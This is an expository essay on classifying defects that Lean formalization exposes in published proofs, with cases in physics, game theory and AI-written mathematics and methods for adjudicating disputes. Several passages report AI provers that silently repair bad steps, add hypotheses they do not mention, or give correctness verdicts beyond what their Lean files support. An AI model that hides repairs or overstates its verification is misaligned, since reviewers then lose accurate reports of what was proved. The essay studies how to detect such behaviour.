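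Whether a false claim lies beneath a true theorem also depends on the unit of counting. All the false claims that Axiom found do if the unit is the whole classification, but some may be false main results if the unit is a single paper. The same body of work has had a false main result before. Thompson (1974), in *Nonsolvable finite groups all of whose local subgroups are solvable, VI*, reports that his earlier work had missed a group, so he had to add a simple group to the list in his main theorem. The rest of the earlier work needed no change.

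## Main claims that are false or left unproved

Thompson could correct his main theorem by adding one group to its list. Other main results are harder to correct, and nobody knows whether some of them are true. Showing that a main claim is false takes stronger evidence than showing a milder defect, because an error in a proof doesn't by itself show that the theorem is false.

### What it takes to refute a theorem

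Most theorems state that every object of some kind has a certain property. One object that meets all the printed hypotheses but lacks the property refutes such a theorem. In Lean, the formalizer states the printed claim and proves its negation, usually by supplying such an object.

Someone still has to compare the refuted statement with the printed one and judge whether the authors plainly meant to exclude the counterexample, as Bhargava evidently did with quadratics.

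A coin game shows how much depends on that last question. It involves an e-value, a nonnegative number that is computed from data and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair. A gambler with a capital of 1 bets half of it on heads at even odds. The capital becomes 3/2 after heads and 1/2 after tails, so its expected value is 1 if the coin is fair, and it is a valid e-value.

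Suppose the theorem is that the expected capital is at most 1 under any stopping rule. A gambler who learns the result of the toss before deciding whether to stop can keep the original 1 on tails and take 3/2 on heads, so the expected capital is (1 + 3/2)/2 = 5/4. This calculation shows that the theorem is false if it explicitly allows rules that use the result of the toss. If the usual condition that the rule may use only earlier tosses was intended but left out, the same calculation shows that a hypothesis is missing.

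Henzi and Ziegel's paper on probability forecasts, which uses e-values, contained a false proposition that they later corrected. She and Wang gave KAPPA the uncorrected version, and KAPPA found the error at the step identified in the correction. A false proposition counts as a false main claim only if it is one of the paper's headline results.

A refutation doesn't show which true statement should replace the false one. After KAPPA refuted the lemma that x² ≥ x, the first draft of its report suggested fixing the lemma with a condition that no reviewing agent had proposed. The agent that checks reports against the records caught this. Otherwise, a reader might have thought the authors intended that condition.

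### A stability test for two Higgs doublets

The Standard Model of particle physics contains one Higgs doublet, a field with two complex components. A popular extension adds a second. The potential V of this extended model depends on both doublets, and physicists call it stable if it is bounded from below, meaning that V never falls below some fixed number. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a theorem for determining which of these potentials are stable, and their paper became a standard reference.

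In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add a theorem from another paper to PhysLib, a Lean library of physics, and found that the theorem was false. He had chosen that paper because its mathematical style would make it easy to formalize and because he thought an error unlikely.

The argument starts by describing the two doublets with a positive number K₀, which measures their overall size, and a vector k = (k₁, k₂, k₃) of length at most 1. Apart from the case where both doublets are zero, the potential can then be written as

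V = K₀J₂(k) + K₀²J₄(k),

where J₂ comes from the quadratic terms of the potential and J₄ from the quartic terms. The 2006 paper claims that V is stable exactly when the following holds, which Tooby-Smith calls condition C: for every k, either J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

Condition C guarantees a lower bound on V for each k separately, which makes the claim plausible, but stability requires one lower bound that works for all of the infinitely many k. For a fixed k, if J₄ is positive, the squared term eventually outweighs the other one as K₀ grows, so V can't fall forever. If J₄ is zero and J₂ isn't negative, V never drops below zero. When J₂ is negative and J₄ positive, completing the square shows that the lowest value of V for that k is −J₂²/(4J₄), which can be arbitrarily far below zero if J₄ gets close enough to zero.

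Tooby-Smith found a potential for which this happens. It has

J₂(k) = k₂ and J₄(k) = (1 − k₁)².

It satisfies condition C, because J₄ is never negative and is zero only when k₁ = 1. In that case k₂ must be 0, because k has length at most 1, so J₂ is also 0.

To see that the potential is unstable, take any whole number m ≥ 1 and let

k₁ = (m² − 1)/(m² + 1), k₂ = −2m/(m² + 1), k₃ = 0, K₀ = m(m² + 1)/4.

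This k has length 1. The first term of V is K₀k₂ = −m²/2, and the second is K₀²(1 − k₁)² = m²/4, so V = −m²/4. With m = 3, k is (0.8, −0.6, 0) and V is −2.25. With m = 100, V is −2,500. Since −m²/4 decreases without limit as m grows, no number c is a lower bound for V.

Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that a potential can satisfy condition C and still be unstable. He wrote and checked the code with little use of AI. The proof directly refutes condition C but not the theorem, which restates the condition in another form. He left the step from the condition to the theorem in prose because readers can follow it in the 2006 paper. It would still be worth comparing the Lean proof with that paper before logging the defect, though this is unlikely to reveal a problem.

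This is a false main claim, even though it fails only for borderline potentials. The test can wrongly approve a potential only if J₂ and J₄ are both zero for some k. If J₂ is strictly positive wherever J₄ is zero, the potential is stable. The error could therefore be given the milder label of a forgotten boundary case and corrected by replacing "J₂(k) ≥ 0" with "J₂(k) > 0". But the theorem was supposed to give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, and the new condition would reject some stable potentials, the simplest being the one that is zero everywhere. The printed condition also explicitly covers the case where both functions are zero, and no other condition that was plainly intended would make the theorem true.

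Much of the paper's analysis still holds. Condition C is still necessary, so a potential that violates it is unstable. Many physicists consider only the quartic terms when they study stability, and the error doesn't affect their conclusions, so Tooby-Smith expects it to have little effect on later work.

He also proved a correct replacement in Lean. A potential is stable exactly when there is a single number c ≥ 0 such that every k satisfies J₄(k) ≥ 0 and, whenever J₂(k) < 0, also satisfies J₂(k)² ≤ 4cJ₄(k). This condition no longer involves K₀, but it is harder to use than condition C because the same c has to work for every k. Nobody knows whether a simpler test exists.

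### The miracle move

Tooby-Smith believes that this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has found in a physics paper, but there is an earlier candidate. In January 2020 the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson replied to Chow's post about such errors with one that a postdoc of his had found in *Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies*, by Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein. The paper, a 1999 Letter in *Physical Review Letters*, had nearly a thousand citations.

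The Letter is about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so two rational players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

In the quantum version, the players make their moves by manipulating a pair of entangled particles. The Letter also considers an unfair game in which Alice can use quantum moves but Bob can't. Bob chooses an angle θ between 0 (cooperate) and π (defect). Eisert and colleagues claimed that when the particles are maximally entangled, one "miracle move" gives Alice at least 3 points and Bob at most 1/2, whatever θ Bob chooses.

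Bordg and He (2019), in *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"*, calculated the scores:

Alice: 3 − 2 sin θ
Bob: (1 + sin θ)/2

If Bob cooperates or defects, sin θ is 0, and Alice gets 3 points and Bob 1/2, as the Letter says. At every angle in between, Alice gets less than 3 and Bob more than 1/2. At θ = π/2 they get 1 point each, the same as if both had defected. This is also Bob's best reply to Alice's miracle move, so the move doesn't escape the dilemma as it was supposed to. *Certified Quantum Computation in Isabelle/HOL* (2020), on a formalization of quantum computing, reports the same flaw.

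In a later paper in 2002, Flitney and Abbott repeated the claim and appeared to confirm it. They calculated Alice's score as 3 + 2 sin θ, which is at least 3 points because sin θ is never negative for these angles. But the formula has a sign error, and correcting it refutes the claim.

The claim would be true if Bob could only cooperate or defect outright, but the Letter says that it holds for any θ from 0 to π. Benjamin and Hayden's earlier *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"* had objected that the Letter considers only some of the possible quantum moves, and showed that the Letter's cooperative equilibrium for the fair game disappears when all of them are available. Bordg and He also checked the miracle move with a wider set of moves available to Alice. The claim fails there too, because the miracle move can leave Alice with only 3/2 points while Bob gets 4.

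The miracle move is a separate result and not a step towards the Letter's central claim about the fair game, so it can't be a false intermediate claim. It is a false main claim, if a paper can have more than one. The log should name it, because "the main claim is false" would suggest that Bordg and He had refuted the result about the fair game. Benjamin and Hayden objected to that result, and their objection needs its own entry.

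Paulson argued that the error must be significant because so many papers cite the Letter. Citations show how many people may have read the claim, but not how many relied on it.

### Three withdrawn manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. One of the three is "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", as the URL of its withdrawal notice in Retraction Watch's report shows.

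Errors of this kind can spread to later papers that borrow a faulty construction. Each step in such a paper may follow from the one before, but its main result can still be unsupported, so a reader who checks only that paper might find nothing wrong. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that it wasn't surprising for one error to affect three manuscripts, and that he suspected people would find more.

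A faithful formalization of the faulty argument would have stopped at the bad step, but nobody had formalized any of the three manuscripts, as Xena notes. Formalizing only the two dependent manuscripts might not have exposed the error. If the formalizers had turned borrowed results into named hypotheses, as KAPPA does, Lean could have accepted both proofs assuming that the construction worked. The reports would have listed that assumption, but someone would still have had to check it.

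The withdrawals don't show that any of the three main results is false, because the notices describe a "gap" rather than a counterexample. The Hodge conjecture predicts that Weil classes, among other objects, are algebraic, meaning roughly that they come from shapes defined by polynomial equations. A counterexample to the main result of the manuscript on Weil classes would therefore disprove the conjecture.

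Besides the withdrawals, OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes include repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer hypotheses. Some of the original statements may have been false, while all three withdrawn results may still be true, so the number of withdrawals is a poor estimate of the number of false theorems.

### When to call a main claim unresolved

A headline result counts as an unresolved main claim if:

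1. Someone has identified a step that is false, or that the paper's argument does not support.
2. Nobody has repaired the proof or proved the result another way.
3. Nobody has refuted the result.

The three withdrawn manuscripts belong in this category unless someone has since settled their claims. So would a paper whose authors retract a theorem and now call it an open question. A retraction means that readers shouldn't rely on the paper, but it doesn't show that the theorem is false.

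Unlike the undecided entries in a log, an unresolved main claim involves an established defect, and the doubt is only about the theorem.

The label can also change. When a theorem's original proof contains a false step, a new proof makes the defect a false intermediate claim, while a counterexample that no intended condition excludes makes it a false main claim. The entry should therefore include a date, the step that failed, and any later results that depend on the theorem. OpenAI in effect followed such a list of dependencies when it withdrew the two dependent manuscripts, and repairing the first manuscript might restore all three.

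### Why formalization seldom settles the question

Lean's kernel can confirm a proof of a statement or a proof of its negation. A formalizer who has neither has not established whether the statement is true. A false step in the printed proof does not settle the question either, and the dominance paper's main theorem held up despite one.

Running an AI prover on the negation as well as the statement takes little extra effort, and a proof of either would show whether the claim is true. The prover's chance of success depends on the form of the claim. To refute x² ≥ x, it needs one number and a line of arithmetic. To refute the stability theorem, it needs a potential and an argument that the potential falls below every proposed bound, which is harder but still short. To refute the claim about Weil classes, it would have to show that no combination of polynomial shapes, out of infinitely many,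 produces a particular class, and it could fail at this for years even if the claim were false.

Failing to find a counterexample is stronger evidence for some claims than for others. A theorem about small finite objects has some support, even without a proof, if a program has checked millions of them. But a long search is hardly evidence if nobody knows how to recognize a counterexample.

Some claims can't be formally proved or disproved from the axioms in use. A famous example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Hilbert's late attempt to prove it was the one error in his collected papers that Taussky-Todd couldn't repair. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that the hypothesis can't be disproved from the usual axioms of set theory, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it can't be proved from them,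 provided in both cases that the axioms are consistent.

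## Finding and judging repairs that were made silently

The defects described so far are known because somebody reported them. A formalizer can also work around a bad step without reporting it, and the finished Lean file then compiles just as it would if the paper were correct. Finding such a silent repair requires comparing the file with the paper.

### Five ways past a bad step

The corollary on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has a defect that can be hidden in many ways. According to the corollary, the sampling method does not converge at a geometric rate when the parameter β is greater than 2. But the theorem used to prove it applies only if the gradient at least triples when the distance from the origin doubles, which requires β to be at least 1 + log₂ 3, or about 2.585.

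A formalizer who reaches this step and wants a file that compiles has at least five options:

- *Add a hypothesis.* The Lean corollary assumes the theorem's condition. It then says nothing about β between 2 and 2.585, because no distribution in that range satisfies the condition.
- *Narrow the statement.* The Lean corollary covers only β ≥ 2.585.
- *Change a definition.* The condition in Lean compares distances that differ by a factor of three instead of two, as the authors' own correction does.
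- *Take another route.* The Lean proof reaches the corollary without the theorem.
- *Assume the hard step.* The file takes the conclusion for the missing range as an input, perhaps under the name of a cited result.

A changed condition or a new proof route leaves the corollary as printed, so a reader who compares only that statement will miss the repair. A reader can find an added hypothesis, a narrower range or an assumed step by checking the statement and the list of inputs.

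A project that wants a reliable theorem should use whatever argument works, so these changes are a problem only when nobody records that the printed argument failed.

Some changes are accidents. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an inequality that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, proved very quickly for a Lean project on prime numbers. The Lean statement divided 3 by 2 as natural numbers, which gives 1, so the term n^(3/2) had become n. Tao attributed the error to his own hasty review of code that GitHub Copilot had written from the LaTeX.

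### Why provers don't report repairs

An AI formalizer usually works in a loop, which *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes step by step. Given a Lean statement and a prose proof, the formalizer writes a Lean proof with the prose as a guide and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in the loop compares the accepted proof with the prose. If the prose proof is wrong, the formalizer can finish only by proving the theorem differently, so the loop rewards making the repair but not reporting it.

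In one test, GPT-6 Astra was given a bad proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 and asked to write the argument in Lean. The proof relies on factoring p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) = 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is nonnegative when x ≥ −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization. The defect in the original is a false intermediate claim in the proof of a true theorem, but the Lean proof contains no trace of it.

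In their other small example, the informal proof shows that the trace of A² is nonnegative for a real symmetric matrix A by first changing the basis to make A diagonal. The model's Lean proof skipped the change of basis and used symmetry to write the trace as a sum of squares. Both proofs are correct, so a different route in the formal proof is a reason to check the original step, but not evidence that the step was wrong.

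### How often the file and the paper differ

Some differences between a paper and its formalization are easy to see. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. Buzzard's impression, given on Xena, is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. Lean would not have caught an error in the final step of any of those 38 papers. The other 252 files could still contain repairs, because a file can state the paper's main theorem but prove it differently.

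Project dashboards can give the same false impression. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, audited ten formalization targets from a collaborative effort to find faster ways to multiply whole numbers. The platform marked five as proved, but two of those covered only fixed numerical cases of a general claim.

The most systematic evidence on hidden changes comes from She and Wang's comparison. When a language model worked alone with Lean, six of its 23 verdicts went further than the files supported, while none of KAPPA's did. Three of the six rested on a narrower statement or an assumption that the model hadn't mentioned. In the paper on probability forecasts, for instance, the model's proof of one proposition assumed a fact that the paper asserts without proof at the start of the section. In the other three, the model called steps correct without giving any Lean evidence. When the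 same model was used as a chatbot without tools, 13 of its 23 verdicts were overstated.

She and Wang had asked the model to say whether each statement and proof was correct and to point out errors, not just to produce code that compiled, so a badly chosen goal doesn't explain these results. But their comparison is limited because they designed KAPPA themselves, and it has to name every input, which made hidden inputs unlikely from the start. Claude agents also did the grading, using rules that She and Wang had fixed beforehand, and She and Wang then checked it. The six unsupported verdicts don't necessarily mean six hidden defects, because a paper may be right in the range that a narrowed proof leaves out. The model did overlook real defects in the dominance paper, where it missed the conditions absent from three results, all of which KAPPA had reported.

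### The Navier–Stokes comparison

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the manuscript has 166 pages, and OpenAI's agents took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the result. OpenAI says its Lean repository contains formalizations of the results in the manuscript.

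Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, but they found that it doesn't follow the manuscript. One mismatch concerns Lemma 8.6, which is about solving Nφ = F for φ, where F is a function of two periodic variables and N differentiates in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. The extra derivative makes the bound weaker, so Lean hasn't checked the lemma as printed.

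The printed argument is short enough to check by hand. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Since F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m + 4). Undoing N can enlarge it by a factor of up to a constant times 1 + |k|, according to an earlier estimate in the manuscript. Taking m derivatives enlarges it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^m. Apart from constants, what remains is at most

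(1 + |k|)^−(m + 4) · (1 + |k|) · (1 + |k|)^m = (1 + |k|)^−3.

The number of pairs k at distance about r from zero is proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r · r^−3 = 1/r², which is finite. The printed bound is therefore correct if the earlier estimate is. The Lean proof sums inverse fourth powers where the manuscript sums inverse third powers, which requires the extra derivative. This change is a convenience and should not be logged as a defect.

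The other mismatch is harder to judge. In the manuscript's uniqueness proof, one estimate bounds a pressure term by the size of the difference between two solutions. The Lean bound also involves the gradient of that difference, and Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time and the printed one at almost every time. The manuscript relies on a cited theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof needs only an easier case of it. Avoiding the harder theorem may have been the only reason for the change. This entry should stay undecided until someone proves the printed estimate or finds a mistake in it.

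The headline of a news report by Reed (2026) uses the phrase "Proof Error", which overstates the evidence. Hansen told reporters, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong," and added that his team wasn't calling it correct either. Reed includes no reply from OpenAI and does not say whether the company will revise or defend the Lean code.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and an algebra paper

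Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ends with Mathlib's statement of the theorem, so there is no doubt about what it proves. Within the proof, though, Asher found differences from the sources. Some results cover only Frey curves, and one definition has changed. One of the sources calls an elliptic curve modular if it meets any of several equivalent geometric conditions. The Lean definition requires a modular form whose coefficients match certain numbers computed from the curve, at all but a few primes. Deriving the geometric version from the Lean one takes a further theorem, which Asher did not find in the code.

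Asher's method is worth copying. One AI agent compared passages from a paper with the Lean code. A second checked the first agent's report against the paper and the code, challenging apparent mismatches and looking for Lean results that the first had overlooked. This second check eliminated some mismatches and changed others. Asher did not establish any errors in the papers, but he compared only selected passages.

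Formalization exposed defects in an algebra paper from August 2026, *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (Enomoto, 2026). The paper counts two kinds of families of modules, which are algebraic objects similar to vector spaces. It conjectures that there are equally many families of each kind at every size, and proves this in several cases. AI systems contributed to most of the proofs, under Enomoto's direction. On July 31 he asked GPT-5.6-Sol to formalize the paper. The next day, the work exposed gaps in the arguments for sizes three and four, which several AI reviews of the manuscript had missed. The model repaired both the arguments and the code.

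By August 7 the model had formalized almost the entire paper. Two days later, a check of the code against the paper showed that the Lean proof of the main theorem relied in two places on extra hypotheses that the model had not derived from the paper's assumptions. Further work removed them by August 10. Without this check, the project would have had a Lean development that compiled but didn't prove the theorem as stated.

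Enomoto's dated account is unusually candid, but it would not be enough to classify the gaps. He reports that they existed and that the model repaired them, without saying what the original steps were, so they could have been routine gaps or false claims. Whoever keeps a log should copy the original step into it before anyone rewrites the paper.

### Recovering a repair

The search for silent repairs has four parts, and it is best to begin with the cheapest.

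One way to find silent repairs is to compare each numbered result with its Lean counterpart, including the definitions that both depend on. Mickus and Petkevičius record the Lean statement as weaker than the printed one if it has an extra hypothesis or a narrower conclusion, and as stronger if it drops an assumption. If the two cover different kinds of object, they may be impossible to rank. For example, suppose a paper states that √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for nonnegative a and b. A Lean version that requires a and b to be at least 1 is weaker, and someone should find out why the formalizer wanted the restriction.

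AI can do a first pass. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that searches for Lean results matching each item in a paper. Each search picks out up to 20 candidates for an item, and a language model judges whether any has the same meaning. A separate mechanical check, which the model never sees, determines whether the proof is complete. In one project, the paper's theorem needs a single constant that works for all sets of numbers, but the Lean theorem let the constant depend on the set.

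Two models classified 98 items from three projects. Both put about 92% of the items in the right category, but they erred in opposite directions. Of the items that Gemini 3.8 Flash reported as fully formalized, 17.9% were not. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognized only 52.4% of the items that were fully formalized. GPT-6 Sol's errors are less harmful when looking for repairs, because a false alarm only wastes some of a reviewer's time, while a missed restriction can hide a defect permanently. The percentages are rough, since only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized.

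A hypothesis can stay in a theorem's statement after the formalizer has rewritten the step that needed it. Lean's `#print axioms` command exposes unfinished proofs, but it doesn't show which hypotheses a proof uses. She and Wang wrote a script that reports which hypotheses a finished proof uses, and KAPPA counts an outside input as a condition only if it appears in one of the hypotheses used.

It also helps to trace in the other direction, by checking which of the paper's lemmas the Lean proof of the main theorem depends on. If the proof doesn't use a lemma, the formalizer has found another way to prove the theorem, and the lemma deserves a closer look. A lemma may have a Lean version in the repository and still not be used in the proof. For example, Bastounis and colleagues found a version of the pressure estimate in OpenAI's code that compiles but doesn't appear to be used in the proof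 of the Navier–Stokes theorem.

**Mapping the prose to Lean.** The reviewer lists the claims in the printed proof and writes beside each one the corresponding Lean result, or "none". This is the most laborious part, and people who only want to know whether a theorem is true can skip it. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that proved helper lemmas need no such audit, because even a bizarre one can't make a faithfully stated theorem false. The people who checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which is about 17.4 million lines long, accordingly concentrated on its statement and on replaying the proof through independent checkers. This was right for their purpose, but it would not find a false lemma in a prose version.

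Bastounis and colleagues note that translating the Lean proof back into prose doesn't avoid the work either, since someone still has to check the translation and compare the two arguments. They also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem of deciding whether a program ever stops. Their result rules out a method that works for every text, but a mathematician can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as they did themselves.

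AI can help with individual comparisons. GPT-6 Astra documented each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in about three minutes, but it had been told which passage to examine and that the translation might be unfaithful, so this is little evidence of how many mismatches it would find unprompted. When there is too much to map in full, the best places to start are steps whose Lean version has an extra hypothesis, short phrases that took hundreds of lines to formalize, and steps with repeated failures in the system's logs.

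One way to judge a silent repair is to state the original claim in Lean exactly as printed, then run a prover on both the claim and its negation. If the claim is false, the paper has a defect, though reporting it requires the same evidence as any other charge against a paper. For example, the bad factorization of x³ − x² − x + 1 gives the wrong value at x = 0. If the claim is true, the formalizer may have changed it only for convenience, as in Lemma 8.6, but the paper's reason for it may still be bad. If the prover can't prove either one, the entry stays undecided.

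### Who judges a borderline repair

After recovering the original step, someone still has to classify it. People can honestly disagree about the class, and they may be harsher or more lenient if they know an AI wrote the proof. Two adjudicators from the paper's field should therefore classify the step separately, without knowing who wrote the proof. An organizer can retype the step in neutral notation, because the prose style may reveal the author.

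Each adjudicator sees the original step first, with the definitions and earlier results that it depends on. They answer the first four of these questions before they see the repair:

1. What exactly does the step claim, including anything it implies without saying?
2. Is that claim true for everything the paper applies it to?
3. Is the printed statement of the result true? If not, which words in the paper show that the authors intended a condition that would save it?
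4. If only an argument is missing, what is it? Write it out.
5. Does the repair change any statement that a later result uses?
6. Is the paper's main result true, false or unknown after the repair?

The adjudicators then determine the class from the answers, taking the questions in the order that separates the four classes. They should not pick a class first and look for reasons afterwards.

Seeing the unrepaired step matters because the same error can be repaired in ways that suggest different classes. For example, the error in the Monte Carlo corollary looks like a missing hypothesis if the formalizer restricts the corollary to β ≥ 2.585, but like a misprint if the formalizer changes a 2 to a 3.

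If the two adjudicators choose different classes, a third answers the same questions without seeing their answers. Questions about what a paper was intended to say can go to its authors instead, preferably before they learn what the dispute is about. An AI-written proof may have no author who can say what a sentence was supposed to mean, so the third adjudicator has to decide from the text. If the third adjudicator can't decide, the log should include both classes and the reason for the disagreement.

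The organizer should also set the rules before anyone looks at a case. She and Wang did this with the answer keys for their test papers. If a defect could reasonably have either of two labels, they accepted both in the key and gave the reason. When a hand check later showed that one of KAPPA's verdicts was better than the key's, they left it scored as a disagreement.

### The Monte Carlo corollary

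The printed proof of the corollary on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo consists of a remark that the corollary follows directly from the theorem. An adjudicator might argue that nothing in the remark is false, and that the defect is a routine gap because the authors only omitted a check of the theorem's conditions, the corollary is true, and the correction changes one number.

The first question rules this out. Saying that a result follows directly from a theorem implies that the theorem's conditions hold, here for every β greater than 2. But at β = 2.5, doubling the distance multiplies the gradient by about 2^1.5, or 2.83, and the theorem requires 3. The implied claim is therefore false, and a false step can't be a routine gap. No hypothesis is missing either, because the corollary is true over the whole printed range, so the defect is a false intermediate claim.

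The fifth question shows that the correction is not trivial. Replacing 2 by 3 changes a condition of the supporting theorem, so somebody has to check that the theorem's proof still works. The authors' correction altered the text of five results, and KAPPA had to check all five again. A repair that changes one constant gets the lowest grade, but the grade doesn't measure how much rechecking the repair requires.

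One of those five is a lemma with a defect of its own. Its proof uses the faulty growth condition, which the lemma doesn't assume. The answer key accepted either a missing assumption or a bad argument as the label, but the fixed questions give a single answer. The lemma is true as printed, since KAPPA proved in Lean that its conclusion follows from a condition the lemma does assume. However, the printed proof treats the growth condition as always true, and it fails for some of the functions the lemma covers. The defect is therefore also a false intermediate claim.

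### The sample-variance corollary

For the corollary on sample variance, the difficulty is how many defects to count. In its pilot run KAPPA faulted only the false lemma, and in its main run it also recorded a separate defect in the corollary, whose printed proof starts from the lemma:

s² ≤ (1/n)Σxᵢ² ≤ 1 ≤ 2.

The two runs might easily have agreed, because the label depended on whether anyone followed up an unanswered question. In the main run, too, KAPPA's final audit at first passed the corollary on condition that someone repaired the lemma. The agent compiling the report then noticed that nobody had ruled on the claim that s² ≤ 1, as the audit required. Another agent refuted the claim with the same two observations that refute the lemma.

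Two adjudicators using the fixed questions should agree on the class. The corollary is true but a step in its proof is false, so the defect is a false intermediate claim whether they blame the lemma, the corollary or both.

To decide the number, suppose the authors correct the lemma and see what happens to the later error. The chain becomes

s² ≤ (1/(n − 1))Σxᵢ² ≤ n/(n − 1) ≤ 2.

The middle of the corollary's proof has changed, so the authors have to edit that proof as well, and KAPPA correctly reported this. But the edit needs no new idea. Both errors come from dividing by n instead of n − 1, so a count of mistakes should have one entry that lists both places in the paper, while a list of fixes for the authors should have two entries. Either rule works if everyone applies it to every paper.

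### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Classifications are more convincing if two people reached them independently, but few audits can show this. The two annotators in the LeanTrail study labelled all 98 items together, so Venturim and colleagues had no separate labels to compare. Mickus and Petkevičius used a single auditor and say that a proper test would need two.

The agreement rate between two adjudicators can be misleading when most defects belong to one class. Suppose they classify 40 repairs using two labels for simplicity, "routine gap" and "more serious".

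| | B says routine | B says more serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says routine | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| A says more serious | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 32 | 8 | 40 |

They agree on 28 + 4 = 32 of the 40 repairs, or 80%, but random labeling would produce 68% agreement. Each of them calls 80% of the repairs routine. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "routine" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both say "more serious" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total of 0.68.

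Cohen's kappa, a statistic that has nothing to do with the KAPPA toolkit, corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375.

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the adjudicators had instead agreed on 16 routine gaps and 16 serious defects, and split on the other eight as before, raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and κ would be 0.6.

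The low value in the table reflects a real problem. Of the 12 repairs that at least one adjudicator thought were serious, the adjudicators agreed on only four. Nearly all their agreement was about routine gaps, which are the least important cases to get right.

With so few cases, κ is also unstable. If the adjudicators had agreed that two of the disputed repairs were serious, one from each disagreement cell of the table, κ would have risen from 0.375 to about 0.57. It is better to publish the whole table than κ alone, and to fill it in before the adjudicators discuss their disagreements, because afterwards the labels are no longer independent. Even a high κ doesn't show that the labels are right, since both adjudicators may overlook the same false step.

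## Which classes show that experts are missing errors

Once adjudicators have agreed on a defect's class, they know how much of the mathematics it damaged, but not yet whether it reflects badly on the readers who accepted the proof.

### Harm and oversight

A defect can ruin a result even if no expert overlooked it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes such a case. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, sent a number theory journal a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different positive squares. The reviewer didn't look for an error, explaining that proofs of this claim almost always hide a subtle mistake and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. The reviewer advised him to formalize the argument in Lean instead. When he did, with AI agents doing most of the typing, he found that the last step needed a claim that his manuscript had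 never proved. This defect is very serious because it leaves the main claim unresolved, but it doesn't show that experts missed an error, since the reviewer hadn't accepted the proof.

Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993, also had a gap, which took a year to repair. Nick Katz exposed it by asking questions while refereeing the proof, so the gap is evidence that expert reading works. OpenAI's three withdrawals aren't evidence that experts miss errors either, unless some named expert had accepted the manuscripts first.

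Experts can also miss errors that leave the theorem true. Henzi and Ziegel's paper on probability forecasts contained two such errors, and both survived publication and a later correction.

The detection-failure indicator should measure experts' failure to notice errors. Because the severity classes are based on harm, ranking defects by class doesn't determine which ones the indicator should count.

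### Conditions for counting a defect

Whatever classes count, a defect belongs in the indicator only if it meets three conditions:

1. An AI wrote the proof, in the version that the experts read.
2. Named experts read that version for correctness and accepted it.
3. The defect came to light only afterwards, and none of those readers had already pointed it out.

The experts need to be named so that someone can ask them what they checked. Neither publication in a journal nor public acclaim is enough. Fukui cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson's view that many, and probably most, papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman complains that people treated OpenAI's October results as solved on the day of their release, before mathematicians had a chance to verify them.

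Approval by other AI systems doesn't count either. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving a promising AI argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. He finds their objections useful but doesn't treat their agreement as settling the matter. Only his own reading could meet the second condition. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, report that the project's metadata for the ten results OpenAI published in August 2026 gives their review status as "agent-reviewed". If they had no other review, no expert had passed them.

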